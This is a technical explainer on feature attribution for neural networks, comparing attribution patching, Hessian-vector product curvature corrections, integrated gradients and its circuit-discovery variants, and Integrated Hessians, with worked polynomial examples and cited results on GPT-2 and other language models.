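# Integrated gradients and Hessian-vector product corrections in feature attribution: curvature, interaction and whether they recover true effects

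## Attributions, curvature and interaction

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network did with a particular input. An attribution scores each part of the input, or of the network's internal computation, by how much it contributed to the output. Anything that receives a score is called a component. In an image classifier, the components are usually pixels. In a language model, they may be the tokens (words or word fragments) of the prompt, single neurons, or attention heads, which move information between token positions. They may also be edges (connections between such units) or learned directions in activation space that each seem to represent one concept.

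Much of the recent interest comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour. Researchers in this field use attributions to choose, from millions of components, the few that belong to a circuit. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that systematic errors in the attribution scores then lead to wrong claims about the mechanism.

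Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d scores. They note that only one prediction constrains the d unknown scores, so infinitely many score vectors fit, and that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition that would pick one. Much of the disagreement in the field stems from this ambiguity.

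### What a gradient measures

A language model outputs a list of logits, one unnormalised score for each token it could produce next. Before computing attributions, an analyst has to choose a metric M that reduces these logits to a single number to explain, such as the log-probability of the correct next token or the difference between the logits of two candidate answers.

The gradient of M with respect to a component is the slope of M as that component's activation changes while everything it does not influence stays fixed. Backpropagation computes this slope for every component in one backward pass, so the gradient takes little compute and is the obvious starting point. But the slope describes the effect of a change only in the limit as the change shrinks to zero, and the changes people care about are larger. Swapping one name in a prompt, for example, moves a head's output a finite distance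 to a different vector. Over that distance the slope can change, either because the component has moved (curvature) or because other components have moved too (interaction).

A function of two variables is enough to show both:

M(a, b) = a + a² + 2ab

Let M = a + a² + 2ab, where the components a and b are both 0 on the baseline input, the reference for the attribution, and both 1 on the other input. The slope in a is 1 + 2a + 2b and the slope in b is 2a, so at the baseline the slopes are 1 and 0. Multiplying each by the change of 1 gives first-order estimates of 1 for a and 0 for b. But M rises from 0 to 4, so these estimates account for only a quarter of the rise. They give b no share, although half of the rise comes from the 2ab term, which is 0 when b stays at 0.

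### Patching, exact and estimated

Inside a network an analyst can also intervene and look. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs that differ in some controlled way, then runs it again on one of them while overwriting a single component's activation with the value it had on the other. The difference between the two values is the patch, δ. If x is the component's original activation, the effect is

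Δ = M(x + δ) − M(x)

and the later layers run as usual, so Δ includes whatever they do in response. The technique goes by several other names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus in the literature on how to carry it out.

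Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through a standard example, in which GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Patching an attention head's output from the first prompt into the run on the second shows how far that head alone moves the model from "John" towards "Mary". Computations that both prompts share, such as recognising that a name should come next, largely cancel.

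*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to define the isolated effect of patching one component and the joint effect of patching a set of them at once. In the example, M starts at 0. The isolated effects of moving a and b are 2 and 0, and the joint effect of moving both is 4. The isolated effects add up to 2, and the remaining 2 is the interaction, which appears only when both components move.

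Activation patching requires one forward pass for each component on each pair of prompts, or on the order of nk passes for n prompts and k components (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). This is practical for a few hundred attention heads but impractical for the neurons in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component.

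Attribution patching replaces the measurement with an estimate, the gradient times the patch:

Δ̂ = g · δ, where g is the gradient of M at x

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to record the activations on both inputs and one backward pass to compute all the gradients, after which only multiplication remains. Nanda estimated that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, making it roughly 30,000 times faster. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to edges, again using two forward passes and one backward pass.

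Nanda presented the technique as a way to generate hypotheses, then test the highest-scoring components with real patching. Kramár and colleagues use it the same way. Underrating a component is therefore much worse than overrating one, because the follow-up patching only checks components that scored highly.

In the example, attribution patching gives the same values as the first-order estimates, 1 for a and 0 for b. The estimate for a is half its isolated effect, and the estimate for b is exactly right. In real models, the size of such errors depends heavily on what the analyst patches. In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small, the approximation was good for the outputs of attention heads and for the parts of heads. It was poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. His explanation is that a linear approximation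 suits small changes, and replacing a whole residual stream is a large change.

Measured curvature also depends on the choice of metric. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, whereas probability is exponential in them, so using probability as M adds curvature that comes from the metric. The point at which one reads a neuron also affects curvature. Kramár and colleagues take the neuron's value after the activation function because M is then closer to linear in it. A report of high curvature in a component is therefore a finding about the model, the metric and the choice of component together.

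### The second-order expansion

Taylor's theorem puts the pieces in order. Suppose there are n components with patches δ₁, …, δₙ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of M with respect to component i. The Hessian H is the matrix of all second derivatives of M. Cut it into blocks, so that Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives that involve one coordinate of component i and one of component j. Then the joint effect is

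M(x + δ) − M(x) = Σᵢ gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + remainder

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i smaller than j. It has no factor of ½ because H is symmetric and each pair occurs in it twice.

The first sum is attribution patching. The second, from the diagonal blocks, is curvature, the change in the slope for component i as i moves. The third, from the off-diagonal blocks, is interaction, the change in the slope for i as j moves. If every patch except δᵢ is zero, all cross terms disappear, leaving the isolated effect of component i, which is gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ plus a remainder. Estimating isolated effects therefore requires only the diagonal blocks, and the correction that Zhang and Wang propose adds exactly this curvature term. Joint effects also depend on the cross terms.

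For the example, the second derivative in a is 2, the mixed derivative is 2, and the second derivative in b is 0:

H = [2 2; 2 0]

The curvature term for a is ½ · 2 = 1, the one for b is 0, and the cross term is 2. Adding these to the first-order estimates gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4, with no remainder, because M is a quadratic polynomial.

Transformers are not quadratic polynomials, so a second-order expansion leaves a remainder. Zhang and Wang bound it for a single component. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving a patch then halves the first-order term, quarters the second-order term and cuts the bound on the remainder to an eighth. For a large patch, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by probing the Hessian at three points along each patch, and the resulting bound held for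 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It presumably failed for the others because three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

Whether an effect counts as curvature or interaction also depends on how the analyst defines a component. A head's output is a vector with dozens of coordinates, so its diagonal block is a matrix, and the head's curvature includes interactions among those coordinates. If the analyst merges a and b into one component, the curvature term becomes 3 and no interaction term remains.

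For components in different layers, the expansion is correct if each δᵢ is added to whatever the component would otherwise have computed, but activation patching overwrites that value. Adding and overwriting are equivalent for a single component, but overwriting an early head and a later one together discards the early head's influence on the later one. First-order scores are also harder to combine across layers. Nanda notes that the scores of heads within one layer add up to a score for the whole layer, but that the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added in this way.

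Several shortcuts assume that the cross terms can be ignored. For example, an analyst can patch random subsets of components, rather than one component at a time, and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that lack it. Kramár and colleagues tested methods of this sort and state that they assume the effect of patching a set is approximately the sum of its members' isolated effects. Their subset estimate is unbiased when there is no interaction. In the example, the assumption predicts a joint effect of 2, but the true effect is 4.

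### Computing with a Hessian that nobody writes down

The Hessian of a function of n variables has n² entries. For the 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸, and symmetry only halves the number of distinct entries. *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) starts from this problem, which was already serious for the networks of the early 1990s. The paper takes second derivatives with respect to a network's weights, while attribution takes them with respect to activations, but the algebra is the same.

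Pearlmutter noticed that a large matrix like the Hessian H is mostly used to multiply vectors, and that the product Hv can be computed without H. Moving from x by a small step r in the direction v changes the gradient by roughly rHv, so one could approximate Hv by subtracting the gradients at the two points and dividing by r. The approximation holds only when r is small, but then subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses precision. Pearlmutter instead took the limit analytically, so that Hv is the derivative of the gradient along v, and obtained an exact procedure.

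Current software usually gets the same vector by differentiating twice:

1. Run the model forward, then backward, to obtain the gradient g. Keep the computation graph of g, the record of the operations that produced it, which the software would normally throw away.
2. Form the number g · v, treating v as a constant.
3. Run a backward pass from that number. The gradient of g · v is Hv.

This is the Hessian-vector product, or HVP. Pearlmutter credits Paul Werbos with deriving it in 1988 by differentiating g · v. Pearlmutter's own derivation applies the directional derivative to the forward and backward equations, and Martin Møller found the algorithm independently by a third derivation. By 2012, when *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* appeared, automatic methods could compute these products exactly for functions expressed as computational graphs.

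In the example, the gradient is g = (1 + 2a + 2b, 2a). With v = (1, 0), the patch for a alone, g · v is 1 + 2a + 2b, and differentiating gives (2, 2). The first entry is a's curvature and the second is its interaction with b. With v = (1, 1), the joint patch, g · v is 1 + 4a + 2b and the product is (4, 2). Taking the dot product with v again gives 6, and half of that is 3, which is the gap between the summed first-order estimates, 1, and the joint effect, 4. This 3 combines curvature and interaction. Isolating one component's curvature requires a v that contains that component's patch and zeros everywhere else, so each component needs its own product.

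A Hessian-vector product takes far less computation than the full Hessian. According to Pearlmutter, it takes about as much computation as one gradient, with time and memory proportional to n, whereas multiplying a vector by a stored Hessian takes time proportional to n². Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per product, or about three times the computation of a single backward pass. They measured a ratio of 2.8 on Pythia-410M, a small open language model.

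They also estimate that computing all the cross terms among n components takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. That seems too high if the software treats all the components as variables of one function. As the example shows, a single product with v = (1, 0) returns a's second derivatives with respect to every variable, so n products should be enough. With n in the billions, though, even n products would be impractical.

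### The disputed number

None of this determines what score b should get. Its first-order estimate and its isolated effect are both 0. But from (1, 1), moving b back to 0 lowers M from 4 to 2, and moving a back to 0 lowers M from 4 to 0. The isolated effects measured from (1, 1) are therefore 4 for a and 2 for b, which add up to 6, more than the whole change of 4.

Nanda describes the same asymmetry in terms of logic gates. If a behaviour needs both of two components (an AND gate), patching just one of them from the clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into the corrupted run, where it does not, restores nothing, but patching a corrupted value for either one into the clean run removes the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself (an OR gate), the pattern reverses. The 2ab term behaves like an AND gate, so b can look idle or essential depending on the direction of the patch.

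Zhang and Wang aim to estimate the isolated effects, 2 and 0, from the chosen starting point. They argue that tools for finding circuits use a ranking of single components, and that cross terms change a circuit's total but not that ranking. If the scores must add up to the full change of 4, they have to include the interaction. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, divides the interaction between a and b. Other methods give the pair (a, b) its own entry. All of these calculations are correct for the same three-term polynomial, so mathematics alone cannot determine which numbers an attribution should report.

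## The case for integrating gradients along a path

In the worked example, the slopes at the baseline account for only a quarter of the rise in M, because the slopes grow on the way to the other input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed measuring the slopes along the whole way and averaging them. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), moves every component in a straight line from its baseline value to its value on the input, then multiplies each component's average slope by its total change. With x as the baseline and x + δ as the input, component i gets the score

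IGᵢ = δᵢ · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x + tδ) dt

where gᵢ(x + tδ) is the gradient of M with respect to component i at a fraction t of the way along the line. Attribution patching uses only the gradient at one end. Economists already had the formula, as the Aumann–Shapley method for dividing the cost of a shared project among participants with different demands.

Sundararajan and colleagues scored input features against a baseline. They used a black image for image models and, for most text models, replaced each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model) with a vector of zeros. Researchers disagree about whether such baselines are neutral.

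### Why the scores add up

IG scores always sum to M(x + δ) − M(x), the property called completeness. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let m(t) = M(x + tδ), the value of the metric at a fraction t of the way along the line.
2. By the chain rule, m′(t) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x + tδ) · δᵢ.
3. Integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes m(1) − m(0), which is M(x + δ) − M(x). On the right, each term of the sum becomes one IG score.

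The network only has to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere, so it can have kinks, such as those from the ReLU function (which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that IG scores for such networks coincide with those for smooth approximations of them. Unlike the second-order expansion, the sum of the IG scores leaves no remainder, however large δ is. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that completeness is a theorem about the method and doesn't depend on any dataset or architecture.

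IG also requires no changes to the network or its backward pass. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients and therefore get the same IG scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation modify the backward pass, and Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which each method produces different scores for two equivalent networks.

### Saturation

The clearest argument for averaging comes from functions that level off. Sundararajan and colleagues use

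f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, so that the output changes by 1. The slope at the input is 0, so gradient times change gives x a score of 0, as if it had done nothing. The slope at the baseline is 1, which gives a score of 2. A Hessian term would fix neither estimate, since the second derivative is 0 at both ends. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct score, 1.

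This levelling-off is called saturation. A component can be responsible for the whole output and still have a gradient near zero, because a small further change in it would barely change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues address this with an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Gradients violate this axiom, but IG satisfies it because completeness assigns the entire change in output to the one feature that changed.

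With some metrics, attribution patching from the unpatched model gives every component a score of 0. Suppose M is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original one. Without a patch, the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is 0. IG takes gradients at other points on the path, where they generally aren't zero.

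Sundararajan and colleagues also found practical uses for the scores. In a chemistry network that predicted whether a molecule was active against a target, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because of a design flaw. The network didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they seek, the researchers used the scores to find that "charles" was a trigger for yes/no questions. These are anecdotes, but the first defect could be confirmed in the network's architecture.

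### Curvature and interaction without a Hessian

In M = a + a² + 2ab, both components move from 0 to 1 together, so a = b = t along the path. The slope in a is 1 + 4t, which averages 3, and the slope in b is 2t, which averages 1. These scores add up to the full change in M, which is 4. The score for a consists of its first-order term (1), its curvature term (1) and half of the interaction (1). The score for b is the other half of the interaction.

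The same thing happens in general, because the gradient further along the path already reflects the second derivatives that the path has passed through. Writing the gradient at x + tδ as its starting value plus the accumulated change, and then averaging over t, gives

IGᵢ = gᵢδᵢ + δᵢ ∫₀¹ (1 − s) (H(x + sδ)δ)ᵢ ds

If the Hessian is constant, the integral of (1 − s) is ½ and the formula becomes

IGᵢ = gᵢδᵢ + ½ δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ

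So each component gets all of its own curvature and half of its interaction with every other component. In the example, the Hessian-vector product for the joint patch was (4, 2), and adding half of it to the first-order estimates of (1, 0) gives the IG scores of (3, 1). When the Hessian varies, a one-step correction uses only its value at the start, whereas IG uses its values along the whole line.

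The equal split applies to terms in which each component appears once. For a²b, moving both components from 0 to 1 gives a slope of 2t² in a and t² in b, so a gets ⅔ and b gets ⅓. Other paths besides the straight line also satisfy completeness. In the example, moving a first and then b gives scores of 2 and 2, while moving b first gives 4 and 0, and both pairs add up to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it gives equal scores to components with interchangeable roles and equal values. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness.

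### Computing the average

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so the usual approach is to add up gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ δᵢ · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x + (k/m)δ), for k = 1, …, m

This is a Riemann sum. Each of the m backward passes returns the gradients for all the components, so the work doesn't grow with the number of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model, which they describe as highly nonlinear.

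Completeness also provides a test of the approximation, because the scores should add up to a difference that two forward passes can measure. In the example, five steps give 3.4 and 1.2, a total of 4.6 where the correct total is 4. Twenty steps reduce the error to under 4%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the totals roughly agree. (Sampling the middle of each interval instead of the end would be exact here, because the slopes change linearly.)

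A matching total doesn't guarantee correct individual scores, though. For a² − b², with both components again moving from 0 to 1, the formula with a single step gives 2 and −2. The correct scores are 1 and −1, but both pairs add up to 0, so the incorrect scores pass the test.

### Which activations move

Inside a language model, "integrated gradients" can refer to several different calculations. The most widely used is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions and runs the whole model on each blend, so every later activation changes too. The score for an edge is the difference between the upstream component's outputs on the two prompts, multiplied by the average gradient at the downstream component's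 input across the blends.

Other variants interpolate activations directly. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with two of them and with a simpler baseline that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. Zhang and Wang use another variant, per-head IG, which interpolates one attention head at a time.

| Variant | What the calculation interpolates | Backward passes per prompt pair |
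|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Token embeddings; all activations follow | m in total |
| Layer-by-layer IG (Marks and colleagues) | Outputs of one sublayer at a time | m per sublayer |
| All-at-once activation IG (Miller and colleagues) | Outputs of all components together | m in total |
| Clean–corrupted average | Nothing; uses the two endpoints | 2 in total |
| Per-head IG | One head's activation | m per head |

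When only one component moves, the completeness formula has a single term. The IG score is then the isolated effect, M(x + δ) − M(x), and the approximation converges to this value as the number of steps grows. In the example, per-component IG gives 2 for a and 0 for b, compared with 3 and 1 when both move. Activation patching measures the isolated effect directly in one forward pass, so the extra computation for per-component IG needs justification.

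Zhang and Wang compared ten-step per-head IG with activation patching. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On the John-and-Mary task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), IG reduced the error of attribution patching from 18.1% to 3.3% in GPT-2 and from 14.8% to 3.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a factual-recall task in Gemma-2-2B, IG reduced it only from 51.7% to 40.6%.

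That last figure is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that the error should shrink towards zero as steps are added. Zhang and Wang's curvature correction, recomputed at several steps along the same one-head path, leaves almost the same error, 40.7%. That the two approximations agree with each other but not with the measurement suggests that coarse integration isn't the main problem. On IOI in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an IG error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about four times the compute. The gradients and the patching experiment may have corresponded to slightly different interventions.

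A different limitation of EAP-IG is that it doesn't inherit completeness. A true path integral multiplies the gradient at each step by how far the upstream output moved in that step, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total distance. The two can differ when the output moves unevenly as the embeddings change, as the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward layers generally do. The same change also passes through edges at different depths, so it is counted more than once. The scores therefore needn't add up to the change in M, and the completeness test can't detect a bad approximation.

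### What EAP-IG gained

The case for EAP-IG is experimental. Hanna and colleagues scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small with plain edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and naming the country for a given capital. They then used a greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and occasionally up to 2,000. To test a circuit, they ran the model on clean prompts while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts.

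With the task metric, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task. The gain was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, where the model completes a year with a later one, and at least 0.2 at every size on the capitals task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges. It left many heads without incoming edges, and once the researchers pruned those heads, its circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP-IG avoided this partly by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. On IOI with the usual metric, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

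Hanna and colleagues found only partial support for the idea, suggested by saturation, that EAP-IG outperforms EAP because it estimates each edge's effect more accurately. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation-patching scores on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its estimation error wasn't consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the activation-patching ranking than EAP's was. It did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges. This fits a method that moves all the activations together, because its scores include shares of the interactions, which single-edge patching doesn't measure in the same way. A faithfulness test also changes many edges at once.

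EAP-IG also needs surprisingly few steps. Circuits found with 3 to 50 steps were about equally faithful, and Hanna and colleagues settled on 5. They suggest that a precise integral may not matter for choosing edges, or that two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image. The clean–corrupted average did even better for the amount of computation it takes, since EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. For a quadratic metric and a straight path, the average slope equals the mean of the two end slopes. In the example, the end slopes are 1 and 5 for a and 0 and 2 for b, which again average to 3 and 1. Much of the gain over EAP may therefore come from using the slopes at both ends, and little from the points in between.

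Later studies have kept the method and often the five steps. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) used it in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* to find memorisation circuits with at most 5% of the edges in GPT-Neo-125M. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing a model's stored knowledge, chose it over plain EAP because of saturation. Li and Subramani (2026) applied it in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* to components and single neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They also scored the components with relevance patching, which changes the backward pass. The mean rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.36, so the choice of method has a large effect on which components end up in the circuit.

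### A path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path is itself a problem. On an IOI edge in GPT-2 Small, they found that the gradient stayed close to zero for the first and last fifths of the path, so some of EAP-IG's five samples contributed almost nothing. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses each new point by taking a gradient step that brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation, then averages the gradients at those points. They tested it on the same six tasks in three sizes of GPT-2, also with five steps. The table shows some of their faithfulness scores for circuits that keep about 2.5% of the edges.

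| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, subject–verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 Small, naming a category | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, IOI | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, naming a category | 86.5% | 88.7% | 93.6% |

EAP-GP's 18-point gain over EAP-IG on IOI is the largest that Zhang and colleagues report at this circuit size, and it nearly disappears in GPT-2 XL. When the circuit keeps only 1% of GPT-2 Small's edges, EAP-IG is slightly ahead on IOI, 42.5% to 41.1%. For Greater-Than, two tables in the paper give conflicting results about which method is better, though both methods exceed 97%. EAP-GP is also slower, taking 232.5 seconds to score IOI, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP.

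The diagnosis is only half right as a criticism of IG. Flat regions waste samples, which matters when there are only five, but they don't bias the integral, because M isn't changing where the gradient is zero and a contribution of zero is correct. EAP-GP multiplies its average gradient by the total change in the activation even though its path isn't straight, so its score isn't a path integral and completeness fails. In the saturation example, sampling only the sloped part gives an average slope of 1 and a score of 2, twice the true change. Zhang and colleagues also found that using more than five steps sometimes made circuits worse, which would be odd if the score were an integral, since more steps should make the estimate more accurate. Their results support using EAP-GP to rank edges, at least in small models, but they don't show that its scores are closer to any true effect.

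### One number per component

IG gives each component a single score, the sum of its own effect and its share of the interactions. The function 3a + b has no interaction, yet its IG scores are also 3 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address interactions between features.

Defenders of IG reply, as Zhang and Wang do for their own scores, that in practice a circuit search has to rank components, which requires one number per component. Hanna and colleagues' greedy search, for instance, adds one edge at a time by the size of its score. Scoring every pair of edges in GPT-2 Small would add about 528 million numbers, and the search would still have to convert them into decisions about single edges.

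IG also helps a circuit search by giving b credit for the interaction. The isolated effect of b is 0, so a search based on isolated effects would drop b and keep a circuit that produces only half of the full change. With an IG score of 1, b remains a candidate for follow-up patching.

The reply works less well when a component has opposite effects in different contexts. In M = 2ab − b, the slope in b along the path is 2t − 1, which averages 0, so IG gives b a score of 0. Yet moving b from 0 to 1 lowers M by 1 when a is 0 and raises it by 1 when a is 1. A ranking by IG would put b last, and the scores would not show that a and b need to be examined together.

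## The case for reporting interactions as separate terms

An IG score of 0, such as b's in M = 2ab − b, can hide two effects that cancel. One remedy is to report a table with an entry for each component and each pair of components.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, make this case for deep networks. They argue that feature attributions show which features matter to a prediction but not why, and that the reason is often how a feature combines with others. Their method, Integrated Hessians (IH), applies IG to its own output. A feature's IG score is a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among the features as it divided the prediction.

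Older methods for finding interactions have drawbacks. Neural Interaction Detection, for example, derives interactions from the weights of a feed-forward network, starting with the first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so the method can find different interactions in them. Other methods build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. These methods use every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added.

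### Applying integrated gradients twice

Keep x as the baseline and δ as the change from baseline to input, and suppose that each feature is a single number. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Write the IG score of feature i as a function of the change: IGᵢ(δ) = δᵢ ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x + αδ) dα.
2. Differentiate it with respect to δⱼ, where j is a different feature. Only the gradient inside the integral depends on δⱼ, and a small change in δⱼ moves the point x + αδ by α times as much. The derivative is therefore δᵢ ∫₀¹ α Hᵢⱼ(x + αδ) dα.
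3. Apply IG again by averaging this derivative over the points βδ, for β from 0 to 1, and multiplying by δⱼ. At βδ, the factor δᵢ in front becomes βδᵢ.

The result is

IHᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ Hᵢⱼ(x + αβδ) dα dβ

When i and j are the same feature, the factor δᵢ in front also changes in step 2, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x + αβδ) dα dβ

The entries on the diagonal of the table therefore contain slopes as well as second derivatives.

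Completeness carries over from IG. The entries in row i add up to the IG score of feature i, so all the entries together add up to the change in M. Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness. A second property, self-completeness, says that if a feature's off-diagonal entries are all 0, its diagonal entry equals its whole IG score. They interpret the diagonal entry as the feature's main effect, meaning what remains of its score after subtracting its interactions with all other features. The table is also symmetric, provided that the second derivatives are continuous. (Networks built from ReLUs have second derivatives of 0 almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.)

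For 2ab − b, with both components moving from 0 to 1, the table is:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | ½ |
| b | ½ | −½ |

The second row sums to b's IG score of 0, and its two entries show the cancellation. But each entry is half the size of the effect it represents, because moving b alone lowers M by 1 and b's share of the interaction is 1.

In practice, a sum over sample points replaces the double integral. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points satisfied completeness approximately, and that about 50 were enough for most problems. Explaining a single feature's score takes one Hessian-vector product per point, which is much less computation than filling in the whole table. If no single baseline seems natural, users can average over many baselines from the training data, a variant the paper calls Expected Hessians.

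### Two inputs that integrated gradients can't distinguish

Their main illustration is XOR, a function of two binary features that is high when exactly one of them is on and low otherwise. They trained a small network to compute it and used the input with both features off as the baseline. IG gives both features a score of 0 when both are off, because the input is then the baseline. It also gives both a score of 0 when both are on. The output there equals the baseline output, so the scores must add up to 0, and they must be equal because the two features play identical roles.

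The IH table for the "off" input contains only zeros. For the "on" input, the diagonal entries are 5.48 and the off-diagonal entries are −5.48. Each feature raises the output, and the interaction cancels the increase. The size and signs of the entries are informative, but the equal and opposite pattern isn't, because it follows from each row summing to 0.

XOR is also a good argument against taking the Hessian only at the input. The trained network is flat around all four inputs, so the second derivatives there are 0, and a method that evaluates the Hessian only there finds no interaction. IH finds one because it also samples the region between the baseline and the input, where the output rises and falls.

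The zeros correctly add up to the total change in the output, which is also zero, so someone who prefers one score per feature could defend them. But removing one of the features would change the output, and a person deciding whether to remove it can't learn that from the zeros.

### Where half of the interaction goes

We can check the size of the entries with a polynomial version of XOR, x + y − 2xy. At (1, 1), the term −2xy lowers the function by 2. The IH table has ½ in both diagonal entries and −½ in both off-diagonal entries, so its interaction terms sum to −1.

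The reason is easiest to see in the product f = xy, with both features moving from 0 to 1. This function is pure interaction, since moving either feature alone does nothing. IG gives x half of the product, ½xy. Applying IG to ½xy halves it again and gives ¼ to x and ¼ to y. The same happens to the half that y received, so all four entries are ¼:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | ¼ | ¼ |
| y | ¼ | ¼ |

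The extra first-order term puts half of the interaction on the diagonal, where Janizek and colleagues would read it as main effects. This happens because the slope in x equals y, which rises along the path, so the average slope in x contains some of the interaction.

For the running example, M = a + a² + 2ab, the table is:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows add up to the IG scores, 3 and 1, and the whole table adds up to 4. But the off-diagonal entries add up to only 1, while the interaction is 2. The table also gives b a main effect of 0.5, although b has no effect on M when a stays at 0. Self-completeness guarantees only that a feature without interactions keeps its whole score on the diagonal, so the diagonal entries of other features can still include interactions.

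For polynomials with a baseline of 0, IG divides each product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents, and applying IG twice multiplies the shares. For x^p · y^q, the two off-diagonal entries together contain 2pq/(p + q)² of the term. That is ½ for xy and 4/9 for x²y, but only 0.18 for xy⁹.

The same thing is visible in the integral. The second derivatives depend on α and β only through their product, s = αβ, so the double integral reduces to a single one:

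IHᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹ s ln(1/s) Hᵢⱼ(x + sδ) ds

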